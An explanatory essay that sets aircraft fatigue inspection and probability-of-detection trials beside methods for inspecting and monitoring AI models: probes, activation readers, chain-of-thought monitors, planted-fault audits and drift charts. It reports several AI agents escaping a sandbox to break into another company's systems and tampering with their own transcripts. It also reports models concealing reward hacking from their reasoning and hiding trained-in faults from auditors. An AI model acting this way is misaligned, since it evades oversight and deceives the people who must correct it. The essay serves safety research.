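De Havilland designed the Comet by the safe-life method, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and the operator repairs or replaces it before then. This can work without inspecting for cracks, but only if the estimate is right for the weakest part in the fleet. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016) explain in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* that the method could not guarantee safety without making the service lives of major components too short to be economical.

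A manufacturing error can also invalidate the estimate. In 1990 an Australian air force trainer, an Aermacchi MB-326H, lost a wing after about 70 per cent of its declared safe life, because of a crack that had started at a badly drilled bolt hole. Designers still use the safe-life method for landing gear, which is difficult to make safe in other ways.

Commercial aircraft makers adopted fail-safe design in the late 1950s. A fail-safe structure has more than one path for the load, so if one member breaks, the others can carry the load until an inspector finds the break. Some designs also include straps that stop a spreading crack. The Comet's cabin had no such straps, and later analysis showed that the cabin could survive a long crack along some lines but not others.

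Both methods assumed that a new structure was essentially sound. On 22 December 1969, an American F-111 military aircraft lost its left wing after only 107 flying hours. A flaw about 23 millimetres long had formed in a steel wing fitting during manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. The flaw grew through fatigue for a short period before the fitting broke.

This accident, together with early cracking in another military aircraft, led the US Air Force to adopt damage-tolerant design in the 1970s. Under this method, engineers assume that a crack is already present and set the inspection interval from its growth:

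1. They assume a crack in a critical place, as large as the largest that an inspection might have missed.
2. They use calculations and tests to find how long it would take to cause a failure under service loads.
3. They set the interval so that the crack cannot cause a failure within two inspection periods.
4. After an inspection that finds nothing, they again assume a crack of the largest size that the inspector might have missed.

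The Air Force's rules specified how large a crack engineers had to assume was still present after an inspection. For a bolt or rivet hole inspected in service, for example, they had to assume a crack extending a quarter of an inch beyond the head of the fastener. A clean inspection therefore shows only that any remaining crack is probably smaller than a certain size, so the aircraft can be used for only a limited further period.

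A proof test can serve the same purpose if engineers choose the load and interval with crack growth in mind. The Air Force tested F-111s at −40 °C, where steel is generally more brittle and breaks from smaller flaws. An aircraft that survived could not have a flaw above a certain size. The Comet's proof tests also ruled out very long cracks, but nobody had calculated how soon a shorter one would become dangerous.

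Some parts are impossible to inspect. The Air Force accepted such a part if the assumed flaw would not cause failure within two design lifetimes. Civil authorities were stricter and classed these parts as safe-life. Damage tolerance is now the standard for civil airliners too, and the FAA describes it as combining features of the two earlier methods.

### Lusaka, 1977

On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter operated by the British airline Dan-Air was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when its right horizontal stabiliser, one of the two small wings at the tail, broke off. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all six people on board. It was 14 years old and had flown 47,621 hours, fewer than its design goal of 60,000.

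Boeing had designed the stabiliser to be fail-safe. Its rear spar, the beam running along its length, had several connected members. A fatigue crack started at a fastener hole in the top member, but the designers had expected any cracks to appear at the fittings that attached the spar to the aircraft, and inspections concentrated on those fittings.

The recommended inspection of the stabiliser took less than half an hour, which suggests that it was visual. According to the official British findings, the Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* (2022), such inspections could not detect a partial crack in the spar's top member but would probably have revealed a complete break. But Wanhill and colleagues point out that once the top member had broken, the rest of the spar could not carry the load long enough for anyone to find the damage. No practical inspection interval was therefore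 short enough to catch the break in time.

The stabiliser had also never had a fatigue test. Neither British nor American rules required one for a structure the maker had declared fail-safe. Boeing had changed the design for this version of the 707, using stainless steel for much of the upper skin. The FAA's case history *Boeing 707-300* explains that changes meant to strengthen the stabiliser also increased the fatigue loads on it. A full-scale test after the accident reproduced the failure.

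The Lusaka accident showed that a second load path protects an aircraft only if inspectors can find the failure of the first in time. In response, airworthiness authorities reviewed older aircraft and concluded that some needed additional inspections because existing methods and schedules were inadequate.

### Aloha Airlines, 1988

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of cabin skin and supporting structure as it climbed over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, mostly after short flights on which the cabin did not always reach full pressure.

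The maker had joined the overlapping sheets of skin with glue and rivets, and the glue was supposed to spread the load across the joint. The bond in this aircraft was defective, so moisture got in, corrosion separated the sheets, and the rivets had to carry the load. The rivet holes had sharp edges, and fatigue cracks started at many holes along the same row.

Each crack could be short and seem harmless by itself, but together they weakened the joint and linked up quickly. A critical length calculated for a single crack in sound metal does not apply to a row of cracks. Inspectors have less time to find them, and the structure may lose its fail-safe strength. On the Aloha aircraft, straps that should have limited the tear had also come loose from the skin.

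Wanhill and colleagues attribute the missed cracks to the airline's poor maintenance, because inspectors could have found them. Boeing had recommended inspections of these joints since 1972, and the FAA had issued a binding order in 1987.

The industry had long kept old aircraft in service by inspecting and repairing them repeatedly, but after the Aloha accident it gave more weight to replacing parts or retiring aircraft. In 2011 the FAA introduced a limit of validity for large airliners, based on full-scale tests to find when widespread cracking begins. The limit brings back something like a safe life, because inspection alone may not be enough once many places crack at the same time. Operators also began checking for corrosion at calendar intervals, since an aircraft can corrode while parked.

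### Measuring what inspectors miss

Damage-tolerant design depends on knowing how large a crack an inspector might overlook. Engineers describe this with the probability of detection, the share of faults of a given kind and size that an inspection method finds. They measure it in a planted-fault trial, in which they put known faults into some of the specimens.

In a typical trial, inspectors examine a mixture of cracked and sound specimens without knowing which are which. Engineers then plot the share of cracks found against crack length. They also count false alarms on the sound specimens. Without those specimens, an inspector could get a perfect score by reporting a crack every time.

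A common target is the crack size that a method finds at least 90 per cent of the time, established with 95 per cent confidence. The simplest way to demonstrate this is to find 29 cracks of that size out of 29. If the true probability of detection were only 90 per cent, the chance of finding all 29 would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

An inspection method with a 90 per cent chance of finding each crack would find all 29 cracks in a test less than 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the true probability is higher than 90 per cent. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent threshold. The calculation is the same as for a clean service record, and the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, with an upper limit on the miss rate of 3/29, or about 10 per cent.

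If the inspector misses one crack, the trial needs at least 46 cracks, and the inspector must find the other 45. Failing the shorter test, which requires finding 29 cracks in a row, does not show that a method is poor. An inspector who finds 95 per cent of cracks has only a 23 per cent chance of passing, and one who finds 99 per cent has a 75 per cent chance.

When an inspection method passes a trial, the result applies only to similar cracks under similar conditions. A method that finds quarter-inch cracks in bare metal on a workbench may miss them under paint or in a cramped tail section. Inspectors in a trial also know that some of the specimens have cracks, whereas in a hangar they may examine thousands of sound rivet holes before they see a cracked one. Trials are therefore likely to overstate somewhat how well a method works, unless the engineers reproduce working conditions closely.

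Repeating an inspection helps little if the same obstacle is there each time. If the first inspector missed a crack because a plate covered it, the second will miss it too.

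## Whether a learned system can be inspected

The weights of a language model are numbers in a file, and the developer can read all of them. The developer can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the computer calculates from the weights and the input to produce each word of a reply. All these numbers are open to inspection, whereas a plate probably hid the crack in the Elba Comet.

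Nobody can tell from most of a model's weights whether something is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released to the public, has about 70 billion of them. Reading one per second would take about 2,200 years and would not show whether the model flatters its users. An inspector who finds a crack at the corner of an aircraft window knows what it is, and engineers can estimate how many flights remain before it becomes dangerous. Researchers are still working out which patterns in AI models come before which failures.

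### What would count as a crack

Inspection protects an aircraft if failure has a precursor, inspectors can see it, engineers know how it leads to failure, and it is detectable for long enough before the failure that an inspection can catch it. Learned systems meet some of these conditions much better than others.

A model's tendency to flatter users is a latent defect rather than a precursor, because it is fully present at release. But a precursor can appear within a single task. An agent may take dozens of steps before it does something harmful, and each step produces new activations. If the early activations reliably differ depending on whether a harmful step follows, they warn of the failure much as a short crack does.

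Checking the inside of a model for early signs of failure requires access to its weights. An airline can open up an aircraft it has bought, but a company that uses a model over the internet normally receives only the replies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessors work from public information and public products, and argue that auditors also need secure access to the inside of the model. They describe four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company being audited. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

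The link between precursor and failure is the weakest point. Engineers understand why a crack weakens a structure and can calculate the effect, but the link between a pattern of activations and a failure usually rests on correlation in a set of examples and may not hold for a new kind of task. Researchers can test the link by steering, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but the results can be misleading.

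Unlike a crack, a tendency in the weights does not grow. Developers can look for it at any time between the end of training and the first time someone triggers it, but they have no growth rate from which to calculate an inspection interval. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so developers have reason to inspect again after such changes.

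When a precursor appears during a task, the window for acting on it may last only seconds, which is enough for an automatic check but not a human one. The window can also be much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a computer-security test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), stated that monitoring it deployed only after the break-in would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, which would have left enough time for a human check.

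### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations to sort cases into two groups. A developer might use one to try to detect reward hacking in programming tasks.

1. The developer collects several thousand completed tasks and labels each one as a hack or an honest solution.
2. The computer records the model's activations at one stage of the calculation for each task. This gives a long list of numbers, *a*.
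3. A fitting program chooses a list of multipliers, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score *s* = *w*·*a* + *b* tends to be high for hacks and low for honest solutions.
4. For each new task, the computer calculates *s* and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

A real list may contain thousands of activations, but this example uses two, with multipliers of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. A task with activations of 2 and 1 scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82 per cent probability of a hack. A task with activations of 0.5 and 2 scores −1.25, or 22 per cent. The developer chooses the probability at which the probe raises an alarm.

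The computer has to calculate the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation and can run while the model works. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and used probes to detect hacks in real time (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). The result is valuable because nobody had planted the fault. The paper's title goes a little too far, though, because a probe can show that activations differ between hacks and honest solutions even if the model doesn't know anything.

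A probe also detects only what it learned from its training examples. If most of the hacks in those examples came from very difficult problems, the probe may have learned to recognise difficulty instead of hacking. It will then miss hacks on easy problems and flag honest work on hard ones. Testing it on a different kind of task would reveal the mistake.

False alarms matter even more for a model than for an aircraft, because a popular service handles so many tasks. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one task out of 10,000, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these faults while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of sound tasks. In a million tasks it will catch 90 of the 100 faults and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. An operator could use such a probe to choose which tasks deserve a slower, more careful check, but could not let it block work by itself.

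### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. It uses two further models, both initially copies of the model under inspection. The first turns a list of activations into a description in ordinary language. The second tries to reproduce the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reproduction, so the description has to carry as much of the information as possible.

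In an invented example, three activations recorded just after a model has read a story about an engineer with a secret are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5. If the first copy writes that the story looks like a staged test, the second might produce 0.7, −0.2 and 0.5, and the squared differences add up to 0.02. If the first copy writes that the user wants a recipe, the second might produce 0.1, 0.6 and −0.2, and the squared differences add up to 1.79. Training favours the first description because its total is smaller.

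Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this process directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. The two copies could end up using wording that helps the second one rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For instance, they mentioned a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

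The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had written nothing to that effect. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. A search of the model's written reasoning, like the ones OpenAI ran, would have missed these cases.

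Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, give a rougher reading. The lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiment rather than a mature paper.

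### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it requires neither the weights nor any mathematics. Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that passes a set of tests. The model writes in its chain of thought that the tests use only three inputs, so a program that returns the three expected answers would pass. A second model reads this, compares it with the instructions and alerts a member of staff, possibly before the first model has written any of the program.

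Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends investing in this method alongside others, but cautions that it misses some misbehaviour and that later changes to how developers build models might weaken it.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked the same trend in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill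 et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

A developer may not notice the loss when it happens. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this ability did not yet exist.

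Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely almost entirely on written records. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete these transcripts, apparently on the assumption that a scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All the alterations it found were small, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed.

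Henry found no mention of activations or of interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, in either METR's report or OpenAI's. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Farnborough's engineers also could not examine the wreckage off Naples, which lay too deep to recover, but they had other Comets to test. A developer that wants to be able to inspect a model's internals after an incident needs to keep the model available and save enough of the record to recreate what happened.

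### Trials with planted faults

AI researchers have begun to run planted-fault trials of their own, training a known fault into a model. In the best-known early trial, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal this aim. Four teams then looked for the fault without being told what it was, and three found it.

The trial showed that such an inspection is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often one would work. If the four attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 25 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level that aviation engineers use. All four teams examined the same model with the same fault, so the trial could not show whether they would have found a different fault.

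Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in *AuditBench*, starting with 14 kinds of behaviour. These included flattering users, inventing references on AI safety, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who identified themselves as Anthropic researchers. The team trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either 6,000 sample conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing it.

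Many of the resulting models readily described their own fault when asked, which would have made the trial too easy, so the team trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder method used examples of answers that revealed nothing. The harsher one also penalised answers that revealed the fault. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

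The inspector was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that could chat with the faulty model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, or fragments of words, it had to name up to ten possible faults, and a separate model judged whether any was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of faulty model and tool. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools.

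| What the inspector could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of test conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make replies more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the faulty model wrote the user's side | 53.2% |
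| Chat, plus many samples in which the faulty model continued a plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools got the model to produce text in unusual formats, where the training against disclosure had less effect, and did not examine the model's internals. A helper model had to supply varied prompts, because the inspector used the same techniques poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where the inspector could have the model continue a plain text, it never tried doing so.

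Tools that read or changed the activations helped the inspector with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and hidden by the milder method. On models hidden by the harsher method, the inspector did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to inspect were those trained on sample conversations and hidden by the harsher method. Across all the tools, the inspector succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs on these models, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

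Two of the behaviours show how much the choice of tool matters. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of these models, the inspector discovered this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations, and in 15 with either of two tools that did not examine the model's internals. None of the internal tools helped with the model that was too positive towards Anthropic researchers. But when that model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the inspector used this clue to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

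Sometimes the inspector had the evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its program. The internal tool correctly indicated topics related to the format of programming problems, but the inspector then asked general questions about puzzles and code. De Havilland's staff had likewise misjudged the small cracks at the Elba aircraft's windows, but they at least knew they were looking at cracks. The AuditBench inspector was worse off because it could not tell which of many readings indicated the problem.

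Changing the activations also misled the inspector. Models that the team had steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the inspector spent its time investigating those faults.

### How far these trials fall short of aviation's standard

AuditBench tested each tool in 896 runs, but these covered only 14 different behaviours, with 64 runs for each. Repeating a run shows how much luck affects the result, and using four versions of each behaviour shows how much the training method matters, but neither shows how well the tool would find a behaviour outside the 14. Aviation's standard is 29 cracks found out of 29. The calculation behind it would support a probability of detection of only about 81 per cent for a tool that found all 14 behaviours.

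The low success rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. An inspector with a 58 per cent chance of finding each fault would find 29 out of 29 about once in seven million attempts. Aviation engineers would not base an inspection interval on such a method, and AuditBench probably overstates how well it works. The inspector could make ten guesses, and nine of them could be wrong without lowering its score. All 56 models were faulty, so the trial had no equivalent of the sound specimens that engineers include to count false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the original Llama model may have had quirks of its own, which makes it harder to judge what counts as a false alarm.

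The results do not show the limit of what is possible, either. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the trial took place, and better inspectors may learn more from the same evidence. Newer tools are also available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a trial that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. They found that agents with their translation tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is encouraging, but outperforming other methods does not yet establish the tool's probability of detection for a range of faults.

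### Planted faults and natural ones

An inspection trial is useful only if the planted faults resemble those that occur naturally. A saw cut in a metal plate is easier to find than a fatigue crack whose sides press tightly together, so a method that finds every saw cut may still miss cracks. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own models. They planted each behaviour by briefly training a model on a single subject. Earlier research found that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activity. A fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to locate.

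In another respect, the planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because the team trained its models to conceal their behaviour. Nobody trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and users noticed the fault within two days. AuditBench's flattering models were also among the easier ones, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary replies. Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well tools can locate a fault inside a model and understate how easily people can notice an obvious one.

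Researchers also plant only the faults they think of. This matters less for cracks, which all weaken a structure in much the same way. A model's faults have no such common form, so success with 14 or 29 behaviours is weaker evidence about the next behaviour than success with 29 cracks would be about the next crack.

### When training spoils the inspection

Training can, in effect, move a model's faults to places where inspectors don't look. Someone could hide a crack in metal by filling it with paint, but where inspectors look doesn't change where the metal cracks.

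Google discovered an example while developing Gemini 4 Argon. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, as if the penalty had worked, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

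A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks in a certain number of tasks at the start and mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning. If hacks became more common at the same rate as their signs in the solutions, the model would have committed 126 in the same number of tasks at the end and mentioned about 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a modest improvement, even though the total had risen by a quarter and the number of unmentioned hacks had quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

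This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product, but the company compared it with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline in the first. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

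AuditBench reports similar evidence from a deliberate experiment. The hardest models to inspect were those trained with a penalty for answers that revealed the fault. The penalty applied only to what the models wrote, but tools that read or changed their activations also became less useful. Keeping a probe out of training may therefore not fully protect it if training pushes the model to hide the same behaviour elsewhere.

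A developer can weaken an inspection even without training on its results. Suppose an inspection catches a model's fault 58 per cent of the time, and the developer retrains the model after each failed inspection and releases the first version that passes. If the retraining never removes the fault, a faulty version will still pass after two or three inspections on average. If the inspection caught the fault 90 per cent of the time, a faulty version would pass after ten on average. An airline that found a crack would repair the metal and could check that the crack was gone, but a developer may have only the next inspection result to show whether the retraining worked.

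A developer can use one set of measurements to improve a model and reserve others for inspection, without training on the reserved set or using its results to choose between versions. The developer should also count how many versions failed before one passed.

### Whether inspection or behaviour is the better guide

Internal inspection is already in use. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the primary safeguard. Such a monitor can still add protection if it catches cases that other safeguards miss. Similarly, an airline could not rely solely on a visual check that may be unreliable to prevent a cabin from bursting, but it might well use one alongside other checks.

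People who expect these tools to mature can point out that behaviour is becoming a less dependable guide, because models increasingly recognise tests and write down less of their reasoning. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when observed can defeat a behavioural test, but does not obviously defeat a reading of its activations. Two earlier experiments cited by Sheshadri and colleagues offer some support for this. In one, inspectors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. In the other, probes detected when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave.

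The case for relying on behaviour draws on AuditBench, where the most successful methods did not look inside the model, and on the experience of people who build tools for looking inside. For years, many of them hoped to explain a model's workings completely, which would have given them something like the fracture mechanics engineers use for cracks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from that ambition to more immediate problems. Henry, who favours internal inspection, quotes their assessment that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents on long tasks. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

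A more basic objection is that building a probe for reward hacking requires examples that someone has already identified from behaviour. The probe can then work faster than a person, and it may catch cases that look innocent from outside, but the reason to trust it is still those examples. The objection applies less to translation tools, since they can bring up something nobody had thought to look for. Even then, the researchers who examined Claude Opus 4.6 checked the tool's output by other means before relying on it.

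The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether patterns that researchers find in known failures will also appear before unknown ones. Developers could test this with faults already found in service. Atkinson and colleagues learned a great deal about cracks from a Comet that had flown 747 times. Similarly, a developer could keep the weights of every version it withdraws, mix them with versions that gave no trouble, and ask inspectors who do not know the history to pick out the faulty ones. The faults would have arisen naturally, and the sound versions would let the developer count false alarms. A single company could take many years to collect 29 distinct faults, so developers would probably have to pool their withdrawn models.

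## Monitoring behaviour in use and reporting incidents

Inspectors look for faults before anything goes wrong. Monitoring behaviour means watching what a system does in use and comparing it with a standard. It detects failures and near-failures, but not their precursors. An agent that pays the wrong supplier has failed, but if a separate program blocks the payment, the error is a near-failure, and the operator can learn almost as much from it with far less harm.

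Monitoring can take place over several timescales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient, and a system designer who reviews many cases over a longer period to see whether the model needs retraining. The designer can learn from the correction only if someone records it, and needs to know how many reports the system wrote to calculate an error rate.

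### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 to map current practice: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and a third with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted excerpts from 87 papers and the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | Question | One reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare with are often late, costly or missing |
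| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Operators know little about who uses it and why |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service |
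| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Incident records miss harm spread thinly over many people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Researchers may therefore be paying too little attention to how people ordinarily use these systems.

Across every category, practitioners had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, shared little information about incidents, and worked under competitive pressure to release products quickly. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These are opinions from people who chose to attend, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails.

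### Detecting gradual drift

Slow drift is easy to miss because each week looks much like the last. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, adds up small excesses until chance is unlikely to explain the total. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the chart to show when a model's stated probabilities stop matching how often events occur.

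The chart keeps a running score, *S*, which starts at zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the error rate in period *t*, *μ* is the normal rate, and *k* is a small allowance for harmless variation. The chart raises an alarm when *S* passes a chosen threshold, *h*. *S* never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot build up a negative score that would delay a later alarm.

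Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims, and staff check 2,000 of its decisions every week. The normal error rate is 4 per cent, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points, and the threshold is 2 percentage points.

| Week | Errors found | Error rate | Rate minus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 4.2% | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 3.6% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 4.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 5.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
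| 5 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 96 | 4.8% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 104 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 2.2 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming. With 2,000 checks, the standard error of the weekly rate is about 0.44 percentage points. An alert set at three standard errors above normal would trigger only when the weekly rate reached 5.3 per cent, so it would have missed the change.

A lower threshold catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms, and the right setting for one population may be wrong for another. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM chart to watch for growing unfairness in a clinical risk model between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The researchers deliberately added drift and ran the test 16 times on each of three cohorts. At the middle of three thresholds, one cohort produced all 27 false alarms and another produced seven of the eight missed detections.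 A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could easily get frequent false alarms or miss real drift.

### When the right answers are unknown

The insurer's chart depends on staff who know the correct decision, but often nobody knows it in time. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls it impractical to monitor performance directly in such cases.

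One alternative is to monitor the inputs for changes. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) warns that such changes may not affect performance. For example, a hospital's new scanner might produce slightly brighter images that the model reads just as accurately.

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build the last stage of a model so that it can produce many slightly different versions of each prediction. In batches of familiar data, they record how far the most divergent version departs from the main prediction. After release, they raise an alarm if this disagreement is higher in a new batch than in 90 per cent of the familiar batches.

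The method detected a known loss of accuracy in 99 per cent of trials with batches of 50 tissue images from different hospitals. With records of 50 heart patients, it succeeded in only 69 per cent, and the results varied widely between runs. It also raised few false alarms on later hospital records, where the model's accuracy had barely changed. The method assumes that the versions disagree more where the model is wrong, so it does not detect a mistake that they all make.

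A small number of correct answers can help a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few answers that people have checked with many that a second model has judged. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = *J* + (*H* − *J*ₕ)

*J* is the error rate the second model finds in the large batch. *H* is the rate people find in the small batch, and *J*ₕ is the rate the second model finds in that small batch. If *J* is 8 per cent, *H* is 10 per cent and *J*ₕ is 7 per cent, the second model's rate is about three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 11 per cent.

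The monitor then calculates a range of uncertainty around the average error since release and raises an alarm only if the whole range is above the agreed limit. The range allows for repeated checking. An operator who instead ran an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually get a false alarm by chance.

In one trial, Zhang and colleagues began giving a question-answering model harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and one that used only human-checked answers did so at about step 530. Since each step included one checked answer, their monitor needed about 30 fewer human checks, but both alarms came more than 200 steps late. In a similar trial with images, the error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, the one using only human-checked answers did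 so at about step 800, and one using no checked answers never did during the trial.

Another drawback of averaging over the whole period since release is that a long record of good service delays the warning. Suppose a model makes errors 10 per cent of the time for 1,000 steps, then 30 per cent of the time. The average passes 15 per cent after about 333 more steps. If the good period had lasted 10,000 steps, it would take about 3,333. A CUSUM chart would start adding up the excess errors as soon as the rate rose.

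Operators can also save human checking for when it is most needed. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, estimate how gradual drift affects a model's performance without using correct answers, then request some when the estimate becomes too uncertain. Some human checking is hard to avoid. If a tax rule changes in April, users may ask the same questions as in March and get the same confident answers, which are now wrong. The inputs and the model's predictions would not reveal the error.

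### Updates that nobody announces

A company that uses a model over the internet also has to watch for changes by the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. Each check cost very little because it requested only a single fragment of text and the probabilities the model had assigned. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but would not give details.

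The probabilities can change without the service getting worse. A customer can find out what changed by rerunning a fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome differs, for example because the system now refuses a request it used to answer.

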